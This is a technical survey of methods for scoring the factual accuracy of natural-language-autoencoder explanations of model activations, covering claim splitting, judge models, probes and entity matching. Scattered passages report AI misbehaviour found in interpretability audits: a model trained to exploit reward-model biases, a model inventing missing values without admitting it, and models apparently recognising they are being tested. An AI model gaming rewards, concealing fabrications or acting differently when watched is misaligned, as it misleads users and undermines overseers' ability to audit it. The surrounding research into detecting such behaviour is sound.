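MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4's accuracy at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But its accuracy ranged from 86.2% on one collection to 59.0% on ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored only 59.2% on ExpertQA, so every checker had difficulty with long answers on specialist subjects.

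These results are from 2024, and the large models in the table are now several generations old. Researchers who score explanations use newer judge models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they describe as generally reliable but sometimes wrong.

A checker's errors also matter more for explanations than for summaries, because a much larger share of an explanation's claims can be false. Suppose a checker accepts 75% of true claims and rejects 75% of false ones. If one claim in ten is false, as in a fairly good summary, about 4% of the claims it accepts will be false. If three in four are false, as in the explanations of some open NLAs, half of the claims it accepts will be false.

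MiniCheck also uses only two labels, supported and unsupported, and counts contradicted claims as unsupported. It would therefore give the same label to claim (b), which the committee minutes contradict, and to claim (e), which they neither support nor contradict.

### The source text as premise

The minutes are the obvious premise for claims (a) to (c), but they can't settle claims about the model. Summaries raise a similar problem when they add something true that is missing from the source. Meng Cao, Yue Dong and Jackie Cheung described such additions in the title of a 2022 paper, *Hallucinated but Factual!*

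When a summary adds a fact that isn't in its source, a reader can look it up and decide whether to tolerate it, but there is no reference work for activations. If an explanation correctly reports a planned rhyme or the model's guess about the user's occupation, a strict entailment test against the text would mark the claim as an error, even though such claims are what make explanations worth reading.

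In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Marco Bazzani and Dan Mossing built a test from this kind of claim. They collected posts by bloggers of known age, book excerpts from known periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by writers with nine different first languages. They removed every text that stated or directly implied the age, period or first language in question, which left about 2,700 texts. An NLA for the small open model Qwen3-8B then described activations from four to eight random points in each text. The same Qwen3-8B had to name the writer's age group, the period or the writer's first language, once from the text and once from the descriptions. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

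The verbalizer received only activations, so the activations must have contained evidence about the writers that Qwen did not use when it read the text and answered directly. Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. Because of how the test was designed, a strict entailment check would have marked "the writer's first language is Korean" as unsupported even when it was correct.

The result does not establish that Qwen had inferred that the writer was Korean. The activations may have held only clues, such as unusual grammar, and the verbalizer may have drawn the conclusion from them. A judge model can make the same kind of inference. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better than Qwen at identifying these attributes from the text alone, so with Opus as the judge, a claim might pass as supported by the text even if Qwen had never made that inference.

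Asking the target model directly also has problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Claude whether a transcript came from an evaluation, but noted that the question could prompt the model to make an inference it had not made before, and that the model might not answer honestly. The latent-knowledge test raises a third problem, which is that a model may be unable to report something its activations contain.

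### What the model writes next

For claim (d), that the model expects a list of colleagues next, the model's own continuations are a better premise. Bazzani and Mossing sampled four continuations of at most 40 tokens each from the target model and gave them to a judge model along with the source text. The judge compared claims about the text with the text, and claims about what would come next with the continuations. If several continuations of "Dahl then thanked" began with a series of names, they would support (d). The rest of the original document would be a worse premise, because its author may have written something the model did not expect.

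Four samples can miss a fairly likely continuation. If the model would write a list 30% of the time, all four samples would lack one in about a quarter of cases (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and a judge might then reject (d). The samples are also limited to 40 tokens, so a judge can't use them to check plans for anything much later in the text.

A model's longer outputs can sometimes support claims about what it has inferred. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt by switching to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A verbalizer that invented languages at random would not have matched all five. Comparing the explanations with the English prompts would have missed this, because nothing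 in the prompts entailed that the user spoke Russian, for example. That claim was informative about the model even though it may have been false of the user.

Continuations can't be used to check claim (e), because a model that suspects it is being tested may continue the minutes just as it otherwise would. Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge to treat claims about the model's inner state as uncheckable and neither credit nor penalize them, so (e) would have no effect on an average score.

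### Features as the premise

Sparse-autoencoder features come from the activation itself, so they seem a better source of evidence about it. A judge model can read the labels of the features active at a token and decide whether they support an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this and found strong agreement, but they caution that the agreement is hard to measure precisely because the explanations' claims are often more specific than the features.

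Suppose the features active at "thanked" have the labels "elections", "Norway" and "formal thanks". These labels support (a), the committee election, well. They are also compatible with a meeting in Bergen, so a lenient judge would accept (b). A strict judge would reject Bergen because the labels do not entail it, but would have to reject Ingrid Dahl for the same reason, so neither judge could tell the false detail from the true one.

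The arithmetic problem with the rigged code tool was similar. Its attribution graph contained a feature for numbers ending in 91 and another, on the tool's output, for numbers ending in 92. These features fit the NLA explanations, in which Claude had already worked out 491. They were specific enough to distinguish Claude's answer from the tool's, though they would not have distinguished 491 from 391.

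Features can also miss a concept. In Anthropic's auditing game, researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in a reward model, the program that scores answers during training. One bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea of exploiting a reward model's biases. NLA explanations did mention that idea, and it was correct, because the researchers had trained the model to do this. A judge relying on the features would have marked the most important finding as unsupported.

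### Probes and RECAP

A linear probe also reads the activation directly and, unlike a feature, can target the exact fact in dispute. Researchers train the probe on activations for which they know the right answer. The explanation isn't an input to the probe, so a verbalizer's wording can't affect the result. But someone has to choose the fact in advance and collect examples of it.

Dingeto monitored explanations of the small models that read template stories about characters like Mia, using one probe for each kind of fact, such as the character's name or location. The monitor flagged a claim if a probe was more than 90% confident of an answer that differed from the explanation's. Of 1,200 claims about facts the model had already read, 733 were false. The monitor flagged only 27 claims, all of them false. For 63% of the 1,200 claims, no probe was confident enough to give a verdict, because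 many of the facts had partly faded from the activation.

Dingeto's solution, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the model being explained instead of the verbalizer. During the target model's training, small linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations. The training minimizes

L = L_text + w · L_facts,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting text, L_facts is the predictors' loss, and w sets how much the facts matter. The model therefore learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear formula can read. Dingeto measured the result with newly fitted probes, since the original predictors might have developed a private arrangement with the model.

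In the story models, the new probes recovered every chosen fact, while the text loss rose by only 0.001 nats. NLAs trained on these models then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. For the story about Mia, the explanation of the RECAP model got the name, the forest and the compass right. It also made two claims about parts of the story the model had not yet read: that she would juggle, which was a lucky guess, and that she would find an acorn, which was wrong. The monitor returned no verdict on claims like these.

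Dingeto then continued the training of Pythia-160M with 64 chosen words, so that probes could tell which of them had appeared recently in the text. The extra loss was 0.010 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. The results improved, though not as completely as in the stories:

| Measure | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words the verbalizer stated that were true | 6% | 44% |
| Probe ranked a true claim above a false one | 82.3% | 96.5% |
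| The same, after an adversary chose the false word | 50.8% | 95.2% |

The adversary in the last row chose the false word that lowered the reconstruction score the least. The ordinary probe then did no better than guessing, but the RECAP probe still found most of the false claims. Even with RECAP, more than half of the words in the explanations were false, so for the chosen words it would be better to read the probe than the explanation.

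The benefit was limited to the chosen words. For other words, the probe ranked a randomly chosen false claim below a true one 66% of the time with RECAP and 70% without it. Choosing 512 words instead of 64 raised the text loss by 0.14–0.20 nats, a much more noticeable increase. The effect also faded quickly. After 250 steps of further training without the predictors, a new probe's accuracy at identifying which of the 64 words had appeared at a given position fell from 99% to 32%. Using the predictors every tenth step kept it at 89%.

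For the committee minutes, a developer might include Norwegian cities among the chosen facts, but would be unlikely to include Ingrid Dahl. Claim (e) is harder still, because the predictors need correct answers to learn from and (e) has none. A developer could use prompts that do or do not announce a test, but the probe might learn to detect the announcement rather than the suspicion. RECAP also changes what it measures, so if a probe finds Oslo in a RECAP model, Oslo may be there because the developer trained the model to keep it. Dingeto adds that the stored facts may have no effect on behaviour, so finding them can't establish (d) if (d) means that the model uses the information.

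### When the explanation copies the text

A verbalizer could pass the entailment test by copying the source. If the explanation at "thanked" were "The committee met in Oslo on 9 March and elected Ingrid Dahl as chair", the source would support every claim in it. A reader would learn that those words could be recovered from the activation, but nothing about the model's predictions or tentative inferences.

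Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. The explanations are limited to about 500 tokens, so they can't copy a long text in full, but they can copy a short passage or the words just before an activation.

Bazzani and Mossing found that a verbalizer copied more of the text when it received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens instead of one. The 12-token version's explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The researchers also trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The 12-token NLA reached about 0.8, so copying those tokens could account for most of its score. But its results on the auditing tests were mostly no worse than the standard version's, so it was evidently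 doing more than copying.

Language models may also favour copied text when they act as scorers. Tam and colleagues tested whether models gave a higher probability to a faithful summary than to an unfaithful one. BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, did so 72.4% of the time when the unfaithful summaries were newly written, but only 9.6% of the time when they were copied word for word from the article. A copied sentence can be unfaithful if it loses its context, for example if "she" seems to refer to someone else. Current judge models are far stronger, and researchers ask them for a verdict instead of comparing probabilities, so the bias may be much smaller today.

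The latent-knowledge test offers some protection against copying. An explanation that copied the text perfectly would give Qwen the same text it had already failed to interpret, so the explanation has to add something to improve on the text.

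## Splitting an explanation into single claims

A sentence can make four claims, three of them true, but an entailment check returns one verdict for the whole sentence. Researchers who grade long machine-written texts therefore split them into atomic claims and check each one separately. Most of the published figures on how often NLA explanations are wrong come from this method. These figures vary widely, and the studies' conclusions conflict on whether training makes explanations less accurate, partly because the counting method differs between studies.

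### FActScore and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed *FActScore* to grade biographies written by language models. One model splits a biography into short claims, such as "Dahl was born in Oslo", and another checks each claim against Wikipedia. The score is the fraction of claims that Wikipedia supports. People also checked some of the biographies by hand, and the ChatGPT of the time scored 58% by their labels.

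FActScore treats every claim as checkable, which works fairly well for biographies. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) wrote *VeriScore* for answers that mix facts with advice and opinion. It extracts only the verifiable claims and searches the web for evidence. The splitting model also receives the neighbouring sentences, so it can replace "she" with a name.

A score of this kind is a precision, so it doesn't penalize omissions. VeriScore adds recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1. The researcher sets K, the number of supported claims a good answer should contain. If we score only the three claims about the committee minutes, which are the election (a), Bergen (b) and Ingrid Dahl (c), precision is 0.67 because two are supported. If K is 5, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.50. An explanation stating only that the text is in English would have perfect precision, but its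 recall would be 0.20 and its F1 0.33.

For biographies, K can be set from the length of a typical answer, but for an activation it would be a guess, because nobody knows how many facts the activation at "thanked" holds. A verbalizer could also reach any K by stating trivial truths about grammar and punctuation.

### What counts as one claim

The 67% depends on how the splitting model divides the explanation, even though the information in the explanation stays the same. Claim (a), that the text is a report of a committee election, could become three claims: the text is a report, it concerns a committee, and there was an election. Claim (b) could become "there was a meeting" and "the meeting was in Bergen". With (c) unchanged, five of the six claims are true, or 83%. A model that produces longer claims might merge (b) and (c) into "a meeting in Bergen chose Ingrid Dahl as chair", which is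 false, leaving one true claim out of two, or 50%.

Hu, Long and Wang (2024) found in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that splitting can make fact-checking either more or less accurate, because smaller claims are easier to check but splitting introduces errors.

Explanations are probably harder to split than biographies, because many of them are not sentences at all. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example from an NLA for Qwen3-8B. The source text announced an event of a Korean language program, with Cornell gift cards for the winner. The explanation began with a string of phrases about a UC Berkeley student organization, a Korean language club at Loyola Chicago, lunch events, and Korean students from China. One reasonable split gives six claims:

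| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The text promotes the study of Korean | Supported |
| The setting is an American university | Supported, if Cornell gift cards imply it |
| The university is UC Berkeley | Contradicted, on the same reasoning |
| The club is at Loyola Chicago | Contradicted, on the same reasoning |
| There are lunch events | Unsupported |
| The events are for Korean students from China | Unsupported |

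By this count a third of the claims are supported. As a single claim, the whole string is false.

Splitting can also turn a prediction into a statement about the text. If an explanation says that "thanked" leads into a list of colleagues, a careless split might produce "the text contains a list of colleagues". The minutes contain no such list, so claim (d), which is about the model's expectations, would become a false claim about the text.

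When an explanation gets one fact wrong several times, a claim count can treat the mistakes as separate errors or as attempts at the same fact. Lek and colleagues show an explanation of a one-sentence text about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, and then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three attempts contain the letters "ell", as "Grizzell" does, so the verbalizer had apparently recovered part of the name, but neither way of counting gives credit for that.

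### What goes in the denominator

How the judge model treats (d) and (e), the two claims about the model, changes the score more than most splits do. If the judge compares all five claims with the minutes and marks (d) and (e) as unsupported, the explanation scores two out of five, or 40%. If it sets them aside, the explanation scores 67%. The 40% is misleading because the minutes could never have supported (e), the claim that the model suspects a test. But the 67% covers only the claims a reader could have checked anyway.

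The NLA studies all exclude such claims. Lek and colleagues have the judge mark predictions and claims about hidden computation as "not assessed". Bazzani and Mossing sort claims into those about the text, those about what comes next, and those that can't be checked, and calculate accuracy only from claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extract only verifiable claims.

They differ more over invented details that the source does not rule out, like the lunch events. Lek and colleagues count an unsupported claim as an error. Bazzani and Mossing divide the number of correct claims by the number graded correct or incorrect, so a claim graded as neither does not affect the score. Leaving out the two unsupported claims in the Korean example would raise the score from 33% to 50%. But a judge could also grade such claims incorrect, reasoning that the explanation is meant to describe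 this text and that a detail missing from the text is therefore false. The judge's instructions determine which grade it gives, so changing one line of them could move the score by many points.

Lek and colleagues also report how much of each explanation consists of contradicted or unsupported claims, measured in tokens. For Anthropic's four released NLAs, the two measures compare as follows:

| Target model | Share of claims | Share of tokens |
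|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The gap was wider for their own NLA, trained on Gemma-3-12B, where 77.8% of the claims but only 44.2% of the tokens were wrong. False claims can be short, such as a name or a number, which lowers the token percentage. Tokens outside any assessed claim, including predictions about the next words, lower it too.

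### Comparing the measured rates

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims that were true ranged from 64% for themes to 24% for details. Its overall share of false claims is therefore between 36% and 76%, depending on the mix of claims. Even the top of that range is no higher than the lowest share for the four released NLAs. The Opus 4.6 NLA may well be more accurate, since Opus 4.6 is a far more capable model and the released NLAs did better on the two larger models than on the two smaller ones. But the judges and texts also differed, and four models from three families are too few to show a trend with size.

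Denamganaï reports that the normal NLA's rate of plausible claims in the false-start experiment fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text or the world.

The three studies measured the change during training in different ways:

| Study | Target models | Judge | Change in accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude models | Claude Haiku 4.5 for the breakdown by type | Roughly flat |
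| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Fell by up to 11 points |
| Normal NLA in the false-start experiment | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fell by 13 points |

The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction quality and a "confabulation index", which averages the share of faulty claims and the number of writing defects, each relative to its value after the warm start. Writing defects rose by 0.71–1.00 per explanation to 1.4–1.6, roughly doubling or more, while the share of faulty claims grew by at most about a sixth. Most of the rise in the index therefore reflects worse writing, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that writing quality declined steadily. The remaining disagreement is over whether accuracy stays level or falls by around ten points.

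One possible reason is that the mix of claims changes during training. Suppose the share of claims about themes falls by 30 percentage points and the share about details rises by 30. At the Opus accuracy rates of 64% for themes and 24% for details, overall accuracy would fall by 0.30 × 40 = 12 points, even though no kind of claim had become less reliable. Training could plausibly shift claims toward details, because details help distinguish one activation from another even when they are only nearly right. Reporting accuracy separately for themes, entities and details at each stage of training would show whether this happened.

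The rules for scoring bad writing may also affect the results. In the false-start experiment, the judge scored each claim from 0 to 1, with lenient partial credit, but had to give nonsense a 0. If explanations become more garbled during training, some claims that would have gotten partial credit earlier will score 0. The judge also aimed for only one or two claims per sentence, which is coarse for text as dense as the Korean example. With partial credit, an average of 7.6% could mean that a few claims were entirely true or that many were slightly true.

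The smaller NLAs were also limited to 150 tokens per explanation, while the Claude NLAs could use about 500. A verbalizer with less space might use it for names and quotations and leave out the plainer statements that tend to be true, though none of the three studies tested this.

The source texts are less likely to explain the trends, because each study used the same kind of text throughout a run, but they could affect the overall level. Lek and colleagues took their texts from 12 classification tasks, and some were very short, like the sentence about Jonn Hart. They trained their NLAs on documents of at least 128 tokens, so the verbalizer may invent context for a single sentence.

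Differences in training also affect the share of faulty claims, even with the same judge and target model. Lek and colleagues retrained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA with Anthropic's published settings, and 83.7% of its claims were faulty, against 92.6% for the released one. The released NLA had seen many activations from chat conversations, while the retrained one had seen only web documents, and its warm start used descriptions written by a different model. The nine-point difference is almost as large as the disputed change during training. Results from the released NLAs cannot settle the dispute, because Lek and colleagues tested only the final versions. A better comparison would use the same judge and instructions to score several training stages of both a Claude NLA and an open one.

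### How far to trust the judge models

A judge model can be wrong about a claim, just as a verbalizer can. Min and colleagues compared their automatic version of FActScore with human labels and reported an error rate below 2%. That rate measures error in the average score, where wrongly rejecting a true claim can cancel out wrongly accepting a false one.

Lek and colleagues report no such comparison, and acknowledge that their study relies on automated judgements. They require the judge to quote the exact evidence whenever it marks a claim as supported or contradicted. This prevents the judge from making up evidence, but it may also encourage "unsupported" verdicts, because a judge that fails to find the right passage can give that verdict without a quotation. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also worked with its reasoning mode switched off.

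Still, a fairly bad judge would not overturn the main finding. Let p be the true share of supported claims, a the chance that the judge accepts a supported claim, and b the chance that it accepts an unsupported or contradicted one. The share it accepts is then

q = a·p + b·(1 − p).

Since the last term cannot be negative, a is at most q/p. For the Gemma-3-27B NLA, q was 23.7%. If half of its claims were supported, a could be no more than 0.237/0.5 = 0.47, so the judge would have to reject more than half of all supported claims. For the released Qwen NLA, where q was 7.4%, the same assumption would mean that the judge rejects at least 85% of supported claims. We can therefore be fairly confident that most of these claims are not supported by the source text, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

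If a and b stay constant, the formula multiplies any change in p by a − b to give the change in q. If a judge accepts 84% of supported claims and 8% of the others, a true fall of 13 points would appear as a fall of about 10. Only a very poor judge would make such a fall look flat. But a and b may change during training. If garbled writing makes true claims harder to recognise, a falls, and q falls with it.

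The figures of 84% and 8% come from Denamganaï's test of a judge on short true accounts of conversations. The judge accepted 84% of the accounts when it had the right conversation and 8% when it had a different one. Replacing the model that ranked accounts from the explanations with one from another family made little difference (0.605 against 0.615, where guessing gets about 0.5). These checks are useful, but an account of the wrong conversation is easy to reject. They don't show how often a judge would accept "Bergen" for "Oslo". Denamganaï also points out that the false-start experiment did not address whether its judge was valid.

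Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an agreement figure for the grader that decides whether an explanation shows awareness of being tested, but not for their claim judge. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand for this awareness and agreed with the grader 97% of the time. This is good evidence that the grader can recognise a claim like (e) in an explanation, but no evidence that the claim is true.

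Better validation for claims about the text would take little work. People could label a few hundred claims from real explanations as supported, contradicted or unsupported, and researchers could report each judge's error rate for each label. If 160 of the claims were false and a judge accepted 8% of them, the standard error of that rate would be about two percentage points. The claims should come from explanations written at several stages of training, so that researchers can check whether the judge became stricter as the writing got worse.

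Claims about the activation need a different kind of label, based on something researchers put there, because people cannot read activations either. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts. For each, they calculated a direction in activation space from 64 pairs of passages and added it to the model's activations at an early layer while the model read unrelated documents. A judge then decided whether the explanations noticeably drifted towards the concept. The researchers know the concept is present regardless of the document's content, but an artificially added concept may be much easier to detect than a suspicion that arises by itself.

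### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), whom Denamganaï quotes, tested several ways of reading activations on Qwen3.6-27B and found that nearly every NLA explanation contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. If the verifiable claims are largely false, they write, "we put low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". By this reasoning, an explanation that gets details such as the city wrong gives little reason to believe what it says about the model's suspicions.

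Their statistic is harsher than the ones above because a single wrong claim fails the whole explanation. If each explanation made ten claims, and each claim independently had a 20% chance of being wrong, 89% of explanations (1 − 0.8¹⁰) would contain at least one error. Nearly every explanation can therefore have an error even when most claims are true. The figures from Lek and colleagues better support the premise that the verifiable claims are largely false.

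Treating the checkable claims as a sample of the verbalizer's work is sensible when nothing else is known, but we have a specific reason to be suspicious of claims about the model. Claude had the text when it wrote the warm-start descriptions, so it could describe the text correctly but could only guess what a language model would be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. A verbalizer may have learned from these guesses how a claim about a model's thoughts usually sounds.

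But the two kinds of claim can fail for different reasons. An explanation may get the city wrong because the activation at "thanked" no longer contains it, which would fit the low scores of Dingeto's probes on specific facts. A current suspicion that the text is a test might be easier to read from the activation than a city mentioned ten words earlier, if that suspicion affects what the model does next. Claim (e) is also more like a theme than a detail, and themes were right far more often. The error rate for cities and surnames may be the wrong one to apply to claim (e), though using the rate for themes would also be a guess.

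Blank and colleagues' own experiments include a partial counterexample to their inference. In one task, the model had to give the symbol for the element with atomic number 26 without first mentioning iron. According to Denamganaï, the NLAs often named such hidden intermediate steps, in explanations that also contained false claims. However, Blank and colleagues had chosen many of the tasks because a person could work out the hidden step from the prompt alone, so a verbalizer that recovered the prompt could have done the same.

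Another approach is to test one kind of uncheckable claim directly, instead of judging it by the claims around it. Bazzani and Mossing built 62 office tasks that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which Qwen3-8B reliably invented the missing value without admitting it. A judge then rated whether explanations of the activations at the invented value indicated that it was fabricated. In transcripts without any fabrication, only about 1% of explanations indicated fabrication. Even if explanations revealed just one fabrication in ten, such a remark would be about ten times as common where the model had made something up. It would therefore be worth investigating even in an explanation that got many names wrong. However, the results varied widely between training runs, and a verbalizer might infer a fabrication from signs of a broken tool.

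Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar for claim (e). In six evaluations, they changed the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested. More explanations mentioned a test when they added the direction, and fewer did when they subtracted it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. Mentions of testing fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

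Both results make it unlikely that the verbalizer mentions tests at random, but they don't show whether the model believes it is being tested or only represents tests as a topic. The added direction could strengthen either one, and a realistic prompt also contains fewer words that suggest an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time.

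When reading explanations day to day, they look for repeated claims as well as themes. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated each claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Random errors should change from token to token, so they are less likely to recur. Repetition is less useful for catching systematic errors. If the activations at "chair", "Dahl" and "thanked" all suggest a Norwegian city, the same verbalizer may wrongly write "Bergen" all three times.

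Requiring a claim to repeat across explanations can also penalize a true claim that only one activation supports. When Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word, the word appeared far more often in explanations from the start of the model's turn than in those from elsewhere. For fabrication, explanations from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to reveal it. Requiring several neighbouring explanations to agree would therefore keep much of the evidence of fabrication but could lose the secret word.

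In the rigged code tool case, references to deception appeared at the token where Claude gave its answer of 491 but not at earlier tokens. The researchers took this lack of repetition to mean that the model had noticed the conflict with the tool's answer and had not been planning to deceive anyone. That reading assumes that a plan would have shown up earlier, in an activation that the NLA could put into words.

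## Checking names, numbers and quotations against a record

A program can check some claims without a judge model. It can search the committee minutes for "Bergen", fail to find it, and mark that one word as an error. Names and numbers are a sensible place to start, because Kryściński and colleagues found that summarizers most often got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, and less often made errors of negation or common sense. NLA explanations also tend to get names wrong.

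### Counting names

Feng Nan and colleagues turned this search into a score in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021). Entity precision is the fraction of the names in a summary that also occur in the source:

entity precision = (names in both summary and source) / (names in summary).

Claims (b) and (c) contain the names Bergen and Ingrid Dahl. The minutes contain only Ingrid Dahl, so the score is 0.5.

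The score depends on which text the program searches. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) reports on a summarizer that works with a chain of named entities. About 62% of the names in its summaries occurred in the source article, but only 28% occurred in the reference summary. A name that is in the article but not in the reference isn't an error, so the 28% figure makes the summaries look much worse than they are.

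*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (Xiao and Carenini, 2022) distinguishes errors in names from errors in the relations between them. Its summarizer copies whole names from the source, which raised the consistency of names by 2.28 points on average and barely affected how well the summaries covered the important content. But copying names doesn't prevent errors in relations. "Ingrid Dahl met in Oslo on 9 March and elected the committee as chair" has an entity precision of 1 even though it gets the relations wrong.

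### Checking the links between words

The model in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* can catch this kind of error. A parser first breaks the sentence into grammatical links, each joining two words. In the false sentence, "Dahl" is the subject of "elected" and "committee" is its object, and the minutes support neither link. The model estimates the probability that the source entails each link, and the sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. Using the lowest probability instead proved very unstable in practice, even though one false link should make the whole sentence false.

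The researchers labeled the links in the training data automatically. A paraphrasing program wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences. Links found in the original sentence or in a known good paraphrase counted as supported. New links in the program's lowest-ranked versions counted as unsupported. If the top-ranked version also contained those new links, the researchers left them out of training. They then labeled 100 sentence pairs by hand and agreed with the automatic labels 82% of the time.

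On the sentence pairs from Falke and colleagues, the model picked the correct summary sentence 83.6% of the time, compared with 83.9% for people and 72.1% for the question-answering metric QAGS. Even a crude check of relations, which counted how many links the summary shared with the source, did better than QAGS, at 74.8%.

The model is less accurate with synonyms, and in one example it gave "changes" a low score as a replacement for "variations". The links also don't mark negation or words like "all" and "some", so the model has to infer these from the rest of the sentence. It would probably have trouble with NLA explanations, because many are strings of phrases with few verbs to link. Claim (a), that the text is a report of a committee election, describes the minutes instead of restating them, so a model trained on paraphrases might reject it.

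### Detectors that mark the false words

Newer detectors mark false stretches of text directly. Many are tested on RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries from six language models in which people marked the unsupported words. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public benchmark for retrieval-based answers with human labels fine enough to test single tokens. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), RAGTruth contains 13,277 false stretches with a median length of five tokens, and only about a tenth are a single token. Its training data therefore includes few examples of errors as small as one wrong city.

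Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, compared detectors on 900 of the summaries, counting how many characters each one marked correctly:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for the task | 64.1% | 37.9% | 47.6% |
| LettuceDetect | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% |
| Yamada and Arase's method | 42.8% | 38.0% | 40.3% |

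All three missed more than 60% of the false text. LettuceDetect did much better on answers to questions, with an F1 of 64.4%.

Yamada and Arase's own method hides one word of the summary at a time and looks for the source word that best fits the gap. If nothing fits well, it marks the hidden word as false. The best match also shows the reader where in the source to look. In summaries, the method found 50% of the text in obvious unsupported additions and 38% in subtle ones, but only 17–18% in contradictions. Yamada and Arase suggest that contradictions are hard to detect because the source contains something very similar. For example, one summary stated that a pharmacists' association had urged certain laws that, according to the article, it opposed. The method matched the two verbs so strongly that it accepted the false one.

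Hiding the word can also give a wrong name the same score as the right one, which is a more basic problem. If "Oslo" and "Bergen" are each a single token, both leave the same gap in "The committee met in ___", so they get the same score. "Oslo" is in the minutes and fits the gap well, so "Bergen" would probably pass.

As with other checkers, missed errors would matter more in explanations than in these summaries, where only 2.9% of the characters were false. If LettuceDetect had the same error rates on an explanation in which 60% of the text was false, about half of the text it left unmarked would be false. Yamada and Arase tested only answers and news summaries, so LettuceDetect could do better or worse on explanations.

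### Searching for the names in an explanation

The researcher who swapped the names in 400 explanations written by an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B also tried to train the verbalizer to get names right. A program listed the names and numbers in each explanation and searched for them in the text the model had read. The fraction it found became part of the verbalizer's reward, alongside reconstruction. If an explanation mentioned Jake and 17 but the text contained only Jake, this part of the reward was 0.5.

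Over 800 further training steps, the match rate rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The steady FVE is more surprising, because reconstruction had depended heavily on specifics that were mostly false. This suggests that the NLA could carry the same information with fewer false names and more true ones.

The evidence is thin because it comes from a forum post about a single model. Even after the extra training, the program couldn't find more than half of the names and numbers. A match rate can also rise because a verbalizer mentions fewer names, and short numbers can match by accident. If an explanation of the minutes wrongly mentioned a committee of 9 members, the search would find the "9" in "9 March".

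Zhao and colleagues use a score that also penalizes missing names. For AVPO, their method of writing out the text behind an activation, a program collects the proper nouns and numbers in the source and in the verbalizer's text, which they call anchors. If A is the set of anchors in the source and B the set in the verbalizer's text, then

anchor F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|).

The minutes have five anchors: "Oslo", "9", "March", "Ingrid" and "Dahl". Claims (b) and (c) together contain "Bergen", "Ingrid" and "Dahl". Two of these match, so the score is 4/8 = 0.5. Matching is exact, so "nine" doesn't match "9".

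This score was harder to improve. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small verbalizer for one round with anchor F1 as its only reward, the score rose only from 0.232 to 0.242. This may be partly because the verbalizer has to supply missing names to score well, and it can't if the activation no longer holds them. A match rate like the one in the Qwen experiment can rise if the verbalizer just leaves out false names. But the two experiments also used different models and training methods.

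Anchor F1 also doesn't measure every kind of detail. Training the same verbalizer only to preserve the gist lowered its anchor F1 to 0.201 but raised its score on detail questions from 0.335 to 0.422. Many details, such as what kind of quiz a user wants, are not names or numbers.

### Where exact matching fails

Both scores give misleading results for some simple statements about the minutes:

| Statement in the explanation | Entity precision | Anchor F1 | True? |
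|---|---|---|---|
| The new chair is Ingrid Dahl | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| The committee met in Bergen | 0 | 0 | No |
| Ingrid Dahl met in Oslo on 9 March and elected the committee | 1 | 1 | No |
| The committee met in the capital of Norway | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| The model expects the name Astrid Berg next | 0 | 0 | Unknown |

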